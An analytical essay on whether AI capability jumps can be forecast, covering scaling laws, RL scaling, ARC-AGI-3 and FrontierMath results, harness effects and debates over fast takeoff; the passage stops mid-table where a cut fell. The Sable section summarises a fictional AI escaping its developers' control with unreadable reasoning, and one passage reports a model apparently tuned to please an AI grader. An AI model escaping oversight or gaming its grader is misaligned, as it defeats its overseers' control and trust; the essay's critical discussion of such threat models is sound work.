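Researchers can sometimes predict an abrupt change. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. Each learned to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. Before that, each had formed a component that attends to the preceding token. The time at which this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). It typically gave 975 training steps of warning, or about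 15% of training. A rule based on loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

The simple version of Howe's rule failed in an artificial language where the component was useful for other reasons, giving a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. A stricter rule gave no false alarms. These tests used small models and involved a mechanism that researchers already understand. Nobody has an equivalent internal sign for most of the abilities that matter in forecasts of superintelligence.

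### How well scale predicts ability

Scores on particular tasks are hard to predict even when they don't jump dramatically. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined results on 46 tasks from a study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. The other 61% is not the share of abilities that emerge abruptly, because it includes tasks where scores fell, went up and down, showed no trend, or were very noisy, as well as those where scores rose suddenly.

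Small changes in the experiment also affected how predictable the scores were. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but not in another's, which used a different number of answer choices. The data came from only two projects, and better measurement may make more tasks predictable.

Average performance across many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task. Du and colleagues report that Gadre's team fitted a power law to the error averaged over many tasks. A combined measure such as the ECI can also rise steadily while the scores within it change erratically, so a good forecast of the index may be little help in predicting one dangerous or valuable skill.

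Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) improved on these results in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They found that scaling laws for loss hold in models with as few as 4 million parameters if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. With four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law, but with 256 they obtained an accurate one. Small errors still compounded when they extrapolated to larger models. The paper also relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody can tell in advance what those abilities will be. A developer might therefore predict the next model's loss accurately and still not know what the model will be able to do.

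Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, replaced general loss with measures closer to the task. They gave a model an expert's written solution and recorded, at each token, measures such as the probability the model assigned to the next token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign high probability to the correct steps. In a comparison of 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks, a combination of these measures had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

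The method predicted accuracy across an 18-fold increase in training compute with about half the error of the alternatives. This is useful progress, but the predictions start from early stages of a training run, so they can't be made before training begins. They also need a good solution to compare against, so the method would be hard to apply to work that no human or existing AI can do, which is the kind that forecasts of superintelligence are about.

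These forecasts become less reliable when developers change the training method. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows simple power laws in controlled experiments, but that these laws frequently fail in real development. Post-training can change scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute, so the recent benchmark gains of RL-trained models should be analyzed separately.

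### Two opposite errors

People who expect a sudden takeoff should not infer an equally large jump in ability from a jump in a score alone. Researchers should first rescore the same answers with partial credit, use enough questions to detect rare successes, and train more than one model at each size. A jump that remains after these checks is real, but it may still involve something as narrow as handling the format of a multiple-choice answer.

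Loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, so a skill that matters a great deal to people can have almost no effect on it. A sceptic would therefore be wrong to infer from smooth loss that abilities will also grow smoothly. Schaeffer's team claimed only that some of the reported emergent abilities came from the choice of score, not that emergent abilities are impossible.

The argument from emergent abilities to a sudden leap to superintelligence fails mainly on MEASURE. Many of the jumps are sudden on a strict score or across a wide gap between models, and neither kind of jump implies a general leap within a short time. The sceptical argument from smooth loss fails on FIT, because most of the tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined did not improve predictably as loss fell.

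## Reinforcement learning and the benchmark jumps of 2024 to 2026

Those experiments mostly used pretrained models. The largest benchmark jumps since 2024 have come from reasoning models, which developers also train with reinforcement learning. Two of these jumps are much too large to be explained by strict scoring or a lucky training run.

One jump was on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems at launch in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). By then, Epoch had revised the test to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4.

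The other jump was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games have no instructions, so the player has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. At the launch in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest at 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's revised paper of April 2026 gave the best launch score as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the same type of harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

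An ARC-AGI-3 score measures how few actions a model needs compared with a human, not the share of games it wins. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human's action count by the model's and squares the result, up to a maximum of 1. The human count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finishes every level in twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25%, and one that needs 1.26 times as many scores 63%. People solved every game, yet OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

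Squaring can make a gradual gain in efficiency look abrupt. This effect probably accounts for only a small part of the rise, because ARC Prize found an almost binary pattern. Once a frontier model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Most of the rise should therefore have come from levels that models had newly learned to solve.

### More reinforcement learning and longer answers

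OpenAI credits Astra to work on pretraining, RL and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. RL's contribution is easier to see in older models. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024 and combined RL with more inference compute per answer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL compute then grew more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

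The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a nearly controlled comparison, because it built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained base as its ordinary model V3. Epoch AI gives V3 an ECI score of 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, 139.7. Non-reasoning models have gained about 6 points a year, so the 6.6-point difference equals about a year of their progress. The extra training took little compute. R1-Zero, a closely related model, used about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Relative to training resources, this is about as close to a true capability jump as recent models have come, although R1 also uses more compute to generate its longer answers.

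A gain that takes this little compute is hard to repeat. If RL takes 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase RL compute tenfold and add only about a third to the total. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.5. After that, RL compute can't grow much faster than the developer's whole compute budget.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the effect across the industry by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later models. On three of four measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result doesn't show how much RL contributed, because several changes happened within the same few months, including more RL, more inference compute and the use of long chains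 of thought.

### How far an RL curve can be extended

Khatri's team wanted to make RL as predictable as pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and measured its success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had held out from the training set. For a fixed model and fixed training data, the results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

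R is the success rate after RL compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the team's best recipe, B was about 2. The middle column below is calculated from that value, and the last column extends the slope at the midpoint as a straight line against the logarithm of compute.

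| RL compute relative to C_mid | Share of total gain on the S-curve | Share on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% |
| 4 | 94% | 119% |

A fourfold increase in compute takes the model from 20% to 80% of its total gain. Someone who extrapolated from the steep part of this curve would soon predict a larger gain than the method can deliver.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the rest, up to 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most budgets, and that a straight line fits the earlier data about as well. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. After a doubling of compute, the two predictions in the table differ by only five percentage points,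 which is too little to settle which curve is right. By contrast, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pretraining loss covered a ten-thousandfold range of compute.

The ceiling also moves when developers change the model or the method. In one of the team's early recipes, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling, and a larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much RL compute. A flat RL curve therefore shows that one recipe is nearly exhausted. Sceptics would be wrong to treat it as the limit of RL, just as forecasters would be wrong to extend the steep part of the curve.

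### New abilities or more reliable ones

RL would face a different ceiling if it only made models better at what they could already do occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but fewer with many. The base models could also already produce the lines of reasoning that succeeded in the RL-trained models.

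For example, suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each in 2% of attempts. RL then raises the success rate on one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the RL model can still solve only one of them.

Greater reliability can still produce a large improvement in practice, because small gains per step compound over a long task, much as gains per token do over an arithmetic answer. Whether RL adds abilities matters more for future progress. If Yue and colleagues are right in general, RL draws only on abilities that pretraining supplied, and its gains will eventually run out. A forecast that relies on ever more RL would then hold only if base models also improve.

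Later work disputes how general their result is. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, meaning a planned choice or order of training tasks, can also take a model past its base. Yue's team itself found that distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can add new patterns of reasoning. The base model also changes between generations, since companies include text written by earlier models in later pretraining.

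In November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the problem that Armstrong and colleagues used as their example of unpredictable insight. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. One newsletter is weak evidence for so large a claim. But if the proof holds up, it would matter little in practice whether the base model might have found it in enough attempts, because nobody could run that many.

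### Steady ability crossing a test's range

A benchmark score can jump even if capability rises at a constant rate. If a test has a slope of 0.4 per point in the ECI's logistic formula, raising the score from 5% to 95% takes 2 × ln(19)/0.4, or 14.7 points of capability. At 14 points a year, that takes a little over a year.

| Months after the score reaches 5% | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −12 | 0.02% |
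| −6 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 6 | 46% |
| 9 | 78% |
| 12 | 93% |

The test appears out of reach for a year or more. Then the score climbs 60 points in six months, and soon the test is too easy to measure further improvement, even though nothing about the underlying progress has changed.

This explains FrontierMath fairly well. The highest ECI score when Tier 4 launched was 147.5, for o3-pro, and Epoch later gave Astra 167. A rise from 5% to 97.6% over those 19.5 points requires a slope of 0.34. The corrections to the test have little effect on that slope. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model would have solved about 9% of the others, and the required slope would be 0.31.

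This slope is derived from the jump it is supposed to explain, which weakens the argument. It is also steeper than the slope of about 0.2 that Epoch's figures imply for the original ARC-AGI. A test will be steep if its problems are all about equally hard, which is plausible for the top tier of a mathematics benchmark. But it would also look steep if companies had trained their models especially heavily on problems like those on the test.

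ARC-AGI-3 has enough intermediate results for a slightly better check. The last column of the table below comes from a logistic curve through the scores of Opus 4.6 and Astra, with a slope of 0.48. The fit is rough because an ARC-AGI-3 score isn't a simple pass rate.

| Model | ECI | ARC-AGI-3 score | Score on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0.50% | used for the fit |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
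| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 0.43% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 30.2% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 62.7% | used for the fit |

Two models are close to the curve. GPT-5.5 is far below it, and Opus 5 scores nearly three times as high as expected from its ECI. Opus 5 also scored four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the games, although their ECIs are almost the same.

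ARC Prize credited the Opus 5 result to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Anthropic used RL on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, whose format was already public when it developed Opus 5. Nobody has confirmed this. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 and was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern is consistent with targeted training, but one private benchmark can't establish it.

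### The same model in two harnesses

ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on the same day, both on the same set of games. The 62.7% came from its Standard harness, which passes a model's own notes from one move to the next. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
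|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher in the second harness with no reasoning effort than in the first at maximum effort. Changing the harness raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6%. On a test with a slope of 0.4, the same increase would otherwise require a gain of about nine ECI points, or eight months of progress at the usual rate.

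OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and its history condensed. ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also removed the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Sol's place near the curve in the earlier table may therefore be partly luck, and GPT-5.5's very low score may be partly due to the harness.

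The most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts harnesses that use general settings available to every customer and rejects those that contain software made for the benchmark. With a hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 once scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

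Astra's 99.9% score passes Chollet's test and is a better guide to what a customer can do with the model, while the 62.7% score is better for comparing developers. The gap between the scores is not evidence of a jump in training, although training affects it because OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning.

### Work without a checkable answer

Epoch warns that the three measures showing acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming, and that progress may not have sped up where correctness is harder to check. Its fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though WeirdML is also a programming benchmark with automatic grading. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, which suggests that gains from RL can fail to carry over even to checkable work if the conditions differ from those in training. Epoch could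 also have missed an acceleration, because it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data.

Khatri's team saw a smaller version of this issue within mathematics. When they trained a model on small batches of problems, it kept improving on held-out problems from the same collection but stopped improving on other tests. Larger batches avoided this.

The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows how uneven the gains can be. The programmer Simon Willison collected the two security results on his weblog, and the computer-use result comes from OpenAI.

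| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| ExploitBench (security) | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym (security) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7% | 72.6% |

Astra also took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 instead of 75, so it made more progress there than the score alone shows. Even so, a forecaster who saw only the first row would have a very different view of AI in September 2026 from one who saw only the last row.

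Results since October look more like those at the bottom of that table. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks. OpenAI also reported a gain of 6.2 points on GDPval v2, its internal test based on projects in consulting, finance and design, with 22% fewer tokens written.

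Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that the new model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's opinion, though he reports that most user feedback was also negative. One would expect this failure on tasks without a reliable checker, because RL trains a model to produce whatever the grader rewards.

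There is some evidence of wider transfer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the recent growth in AI models' cyberattack skills as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But the success of an attack can also be checked, so this shows transfer only to another checkable field. Researchers have largely not measured how much RL on checkable tasks improves legal judgement or the choice of a research question.

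### Whether the overall trend broke

The ECI shows one clear break in its trend, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In its newer analysis, the rise since September 2024 fits a straight line of 14 points a year.

Astra fits that line quite well. The frontier rose by 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra in September 2026, or about 16 a year. At 14 a year it would have reached 165, so Astra was two points, or less than two months, ahead. Scores for other recent models are uncertain by about three points either way. The index shows no sudden jump with Astra, although ARC Prize described it as a "noticeable step-function change" in frontier capabilities.

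An average across benchmarks can miss a break in one field, and AISI's results suggest that this happened in cybersecurity. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the time horizon for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. GPT-5.5's ECI of 158.7 is about a point below the steady line from GPT-5, so its exceptional cyber results did not appear as a jump in the general index.

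The size of the break is uncertain. AISI had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and few human timings for those. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. A test on which models succeed at nearly everything can show that they are beyond its range but not how far. AISI's two simulated attacks on small company networks give separate evidence of a break. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Neither network had active defences.

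Models from two companies exceeded the trend, so a quirk of one training run is unlikely to explain it. AISI leaves open whether the results mark a new, faster trend or an isolated break. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that progress in cyber ability sped up in early 2026, but not that the new pace will last or that it extends to other fields.

### What one benchmark can support

A single score can refute a claim that something is impossible. Anyone who said in March 2026 that language models could not learn unfamiliar games was wrong by September, whichever harness they prefer. A single score can also show that a given model, with a given harness and budget, can do one kind of task.

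A claim that AI progress in general has accelerated needs more evidence. The forecaster should compare several tests with different slopes, using the same harness and similar effort, and include at least one private test that developers could not have targeted. The gain should also appear in models from more than one company and in work that software can't grade. Measures of the separate training stages would help too. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. Perplexity rises and falls with pretraining loss, so it could show how much of a jump came from pretraining rather than from RL or the harness.

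Without such comparisons, an extrapolation can be right for the wrong reason. In July 2026, when the best ARC-AGI-3 score was 7.8%, Alberto Romero extended the line on the chart in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and guessed that models would saturate the test by the end of the year. Models saturated it within two months, but only in the Provider Adapter harness.

These jumps pass the SOURCE test because RL with automatic graders is a specific training step with a measured effect. They fail the MEASURE test as evidence of a sudden general leap, because the same models that jumped on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath improved along a nearly straight line on the ECI.

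## Forecasts that depend on a method not yet invented

Some forecasters expect a sudden jump but don't expect today's training methods to produce it. Language models' scaling laws and benchmark trends are much weaker evidence about such forecasts, because a new method could relate compute to ability differently. Steven Byrnes published one of these forecasts in 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book the same year that describes a fictional AI that also goes beyond current methods.

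### A brain-like algorithm on a few processors

In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), Byrnes argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, whatever RL, tools or scaling developers add. He expects someone to discover a different learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain. A small group could then take it from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly, even if the AI did nothing to improve itself. His estimates are unusually specific:

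| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Arrival of the new method | Probably 5 to 25 years away |
| Compute to train a human-level system | A thousandth of what GPT-4 took, or about 2 × 10^22 operations |
| Hardware | One gaming GPU might do, but ten data-centre GPUs are more likely |
| Training time from scratch | A couple of weeks |
| Research between the first impressive results and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
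| Time that research takes | 0 to 2 years |

At the price of computation that one commenter on the essay gives, such a training run would cost about $13,000.

Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. He describes the cortex as roughly one learning algorithm, repeated across 100 million similar units that start with random connections. The design is simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it has produced farming, science and rockets. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without a research project first. If neuroscientists had a complete theory of the cortex, programmers could turn it into a simulation with the same abilities. Programmers can't build that simulation today, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

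Byrnes has separate reasons for expecting the last stretch to be short. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in his view, keeps them near existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to build its own understanding. Most of the work would go into getting it to do anything that language models can't, and a system that got that far could improve further with a little more training. Developers could also give it more neurons, run it faster and let copies share what they learn. Byrnes adds that a gradual takeoff requires some obstacle that is slow to remove and that holds a system between "impressive" and "superintelligent", and he can't think of one. In terms of Bostrom's relation, he expects recalcitrance to be low across that range.

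The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence about how much research separates a poor version from a good one, and the speed of the takeoff depends on that. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay at length, proposes an obstacle of the kind Byrnes can't find. The first version of the new method might need a thousand times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take time. Greenblatt expects someone with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Even a simple algorithm can be slow to find and refine. Greenblatt notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, although it took many years of research to develop.

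Another commenter argued that evolution improves brains by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful on their own, and partial copies should be useful too. A third replied that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece, even though engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines. Both arguments are reasonable, and nobody knows enough about the cortex to say which applies.

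Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He compares the undiscovered algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to find despite a million-dollar prize. If the proof that Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 holds up, a language model will have helped to prove the hypothesis, which would count against Byrnes's expectation that language models will only ever help research the way ordinary software tools do.

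### Sable

The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* involves far more hardware. A company trains a model called Sable and runs it on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours to work on a collection of mathematical problems. Sable uses the time to plan its escape from the company's control, and humanity eventually suffers a global pandemic.

Sable differs from the models of 2025 in three main ways. It has a lasting memory. It reasons in raw numerical vectors instead of words, so people can't easily read its thoughts. It becomes more capable as more processors run it together, which the book calls parallel scaling. The video channel AI in Context removed some of these features when it retold the story. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the best models lacked them but could plausibly gain them within a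 few years.

The sudden part of the story therefore depends mostly on inference. Sable needs no new pretraining run that night, which avoids a common problem with forecasts of a leap within days. But running 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours uses 3.2 million GPU-hours, more than the 2.8 million that Epoch AI gives for the whole final training run of DeepSeek-V3. The story assumes that ability rises steeply enough with the number of GPUs for this much inference compute to bring a leap. A real company could measure how steeply it rises on 100 GPUs, then 1,000, then 10,000, before trying 200,000.

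Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as an illustration, not a prediction of the exact route. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier reports that Yudkowsky doesn't think his arguments depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagrees. The book claims that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence and will therefore fail. She argues that this makes sense only if current systems are too different from the dangerous one to teach researchers much. If AI improves continuously, even quite fast, there should be chances to learn from mistakes. Yet fast takeoff gets only two sentences in the book's introduction and no real defence.

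Her second complaint is that the argument predates the technology. Yudkowsky reached the same conclusions in the 2000s, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand and doubted that neural networks would amount to much. The book now cites the fact that developers "grow" AI systems through training as a reason to expect strange goals, but he already expected strange goals in 2006.

An old argument can still be right, and a change of training method wouldn't undermine one that never depended on the method. But facts about current training can then give it little support. If Yudkowsky and Soares use those facts as evidence, they should also count facts about the same training that point the other way.

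The philosopher Will MacAskill also objects to the book's reliance on a sudden jump. He still puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and he doesn't think everything will be fine as long as present trends continue. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called the first two parts of the book the best explanation for general readers of why AI might be misaligned. But its thesis didn't persuade him, because he thought the book left out crucial counterarguments and aspects of the situation.

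*Contra Collier on IABIED* defended the book, and Collier conceded in reply that she had been wrong to call an uncontrolled intelligence explosion essential to its argument. She now claims only that the story requires a radical break between the first general AI and earlier systems. This is a better objection. The story can do without an immediate explosion, because Sable is not yet superintelligent when it escapes, but it still needs Sable to be far more capable than anything its developers have studied.

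The "one try" argument could also apply to a slow takeoff, since at some point an AI would become able to defeat humanity for the first time. But under a slow takeoff, the systems just before that point would be much like the ones just after it, so studying the earlier systems would be more useful than it would be under a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky is right that danger doesn't require a fast takeoff, but his confidence that nobody could prepare depends heavily on a large gap between the earlier and later systems.

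### How large single advances have been

Past improvements in AI methods give some idea of how much difference one discovery can make. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small networks with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

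Most improvements were modest. The largest came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The size of that gain depended on how much compute was available:

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, in small experiments | 7.9 to 29 |
| LSTM to Transformer, at 2017 levels of compute | About 77 |
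| LSTM to Transformer trained on the Kaplan team's advice, at 2023 levels | 352 |
| The Kaplan team's advice to the Hoffmann team's, at 2023 levels | 3.7 |
| Mixture of experts, where only part of the network runs for each token | About 2 |
| Each of the smaller changes tested | Mostly under 2 |

Gundlach's team could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the correction to the Kaplan team's advice together contributed a factor of about 1,300, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. The team also found that gains overlap. Multiplying the separate effects of the changes they tested predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. A forecaster who multiplies the expected gains from a list of promising ideas will therefore tend to overestimate their combined effect.

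These results support the idea that a few large advances account for much of the progress in methods. They don't show that the largest, the Transformer, produced a leap in ability when it arrived. Its advantage over the LSTM grew for years as developers spent more on training, so much of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms may have come from larger budgets increasing the benefit of that one discovery.

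Byrnes's forecast requires a bigger advance than any in the table. His human-level system would use a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and also do things that he thinks no language model can. The Transformer's multiplier was 77 around the time it appeared and 352 six years later. The forecast therefore relies on an advance nearly three times as large as the largest known one, and the brain is the only evidence that this is possible. The past figures don't rule out a factor of 1,000, and an algorithm of a different kind needn't resemble earlier ones.

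The 2023 figures are uncertain because the team extrapolated them from experiments whose largest network had 29 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Chinchilla. The team also measured pretraining loss, which does not capture most of the gains from RL and better data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale as weak evidence that past progress in algorithms is a poor guide to future progress.

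Byrnes thinks this history supports his view. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, other than the Transformer itself, have together raised efficiency perhaps tenfold. He concludes that once people have the right idea, they get close to its best possible efficiency fairly soon, so a new method would not need thousands of person-years of refinement. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering for particular machines and 8 from better data.

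Byrnes stresses that he has no experience of training language models and that the analogy is not strong evidence either way. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a much higher figure in 2025. He guessed that better methods brought about a fourfold gain each year, with many improvements of around 1.2 times, some of 2 times and an occasional one of 10 times. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some hardware gains twice.

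Even if Byrnes's estimate is right, it supports only part of his forecast. Language models needed few big changes to their learning algorithm after 2018, but they needed years of growing compute and better data before they became widely useful. Byrnes answers that a brain-like system would need little of either. That may be true, but the history of language models can't establish it, because the claim is about the different method he expects.

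### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, looks like an example of the jump Byrnes has in mind. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate with Robin Hanson, because a fairly simple program had played Go better without using centuries of human knowledge about the game. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that computer science already has many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list, but together they haven't produced general intelligence. He thought the important question was how many more such tools a general system needs, and that we can't answer it from one game.

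AlphaGo Zero shows that a single learning method can take a program from beginner to superhuman without human examples. But the rules of Go let a program simulate as many games as it needs and determine exactly who won, so the speed of learning in Go may not carry over to work without a reliable grader.

AlphaGo Zero improved suddenly during training. Greenblatt estimates from its training curve that it went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best human between hours 15 and 40. But the field took many years to get Go programs through the human range, and earlier programs that used human games and heuristics had already become quite strong.

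He uses the curve to estimate how much extra compute takes a system from skilled to strongly superhuman. He places a skilled player two standard deviations above the median Go player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above, a gap of 5.5. AlphaGo Zero gained two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. For future AI at about the level of the best humans, Greenblatt expects only 1.2. If compute grows fivefold a year and nothing else improves, these rates give:

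| Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Extra compute needed | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times | 2.0 |
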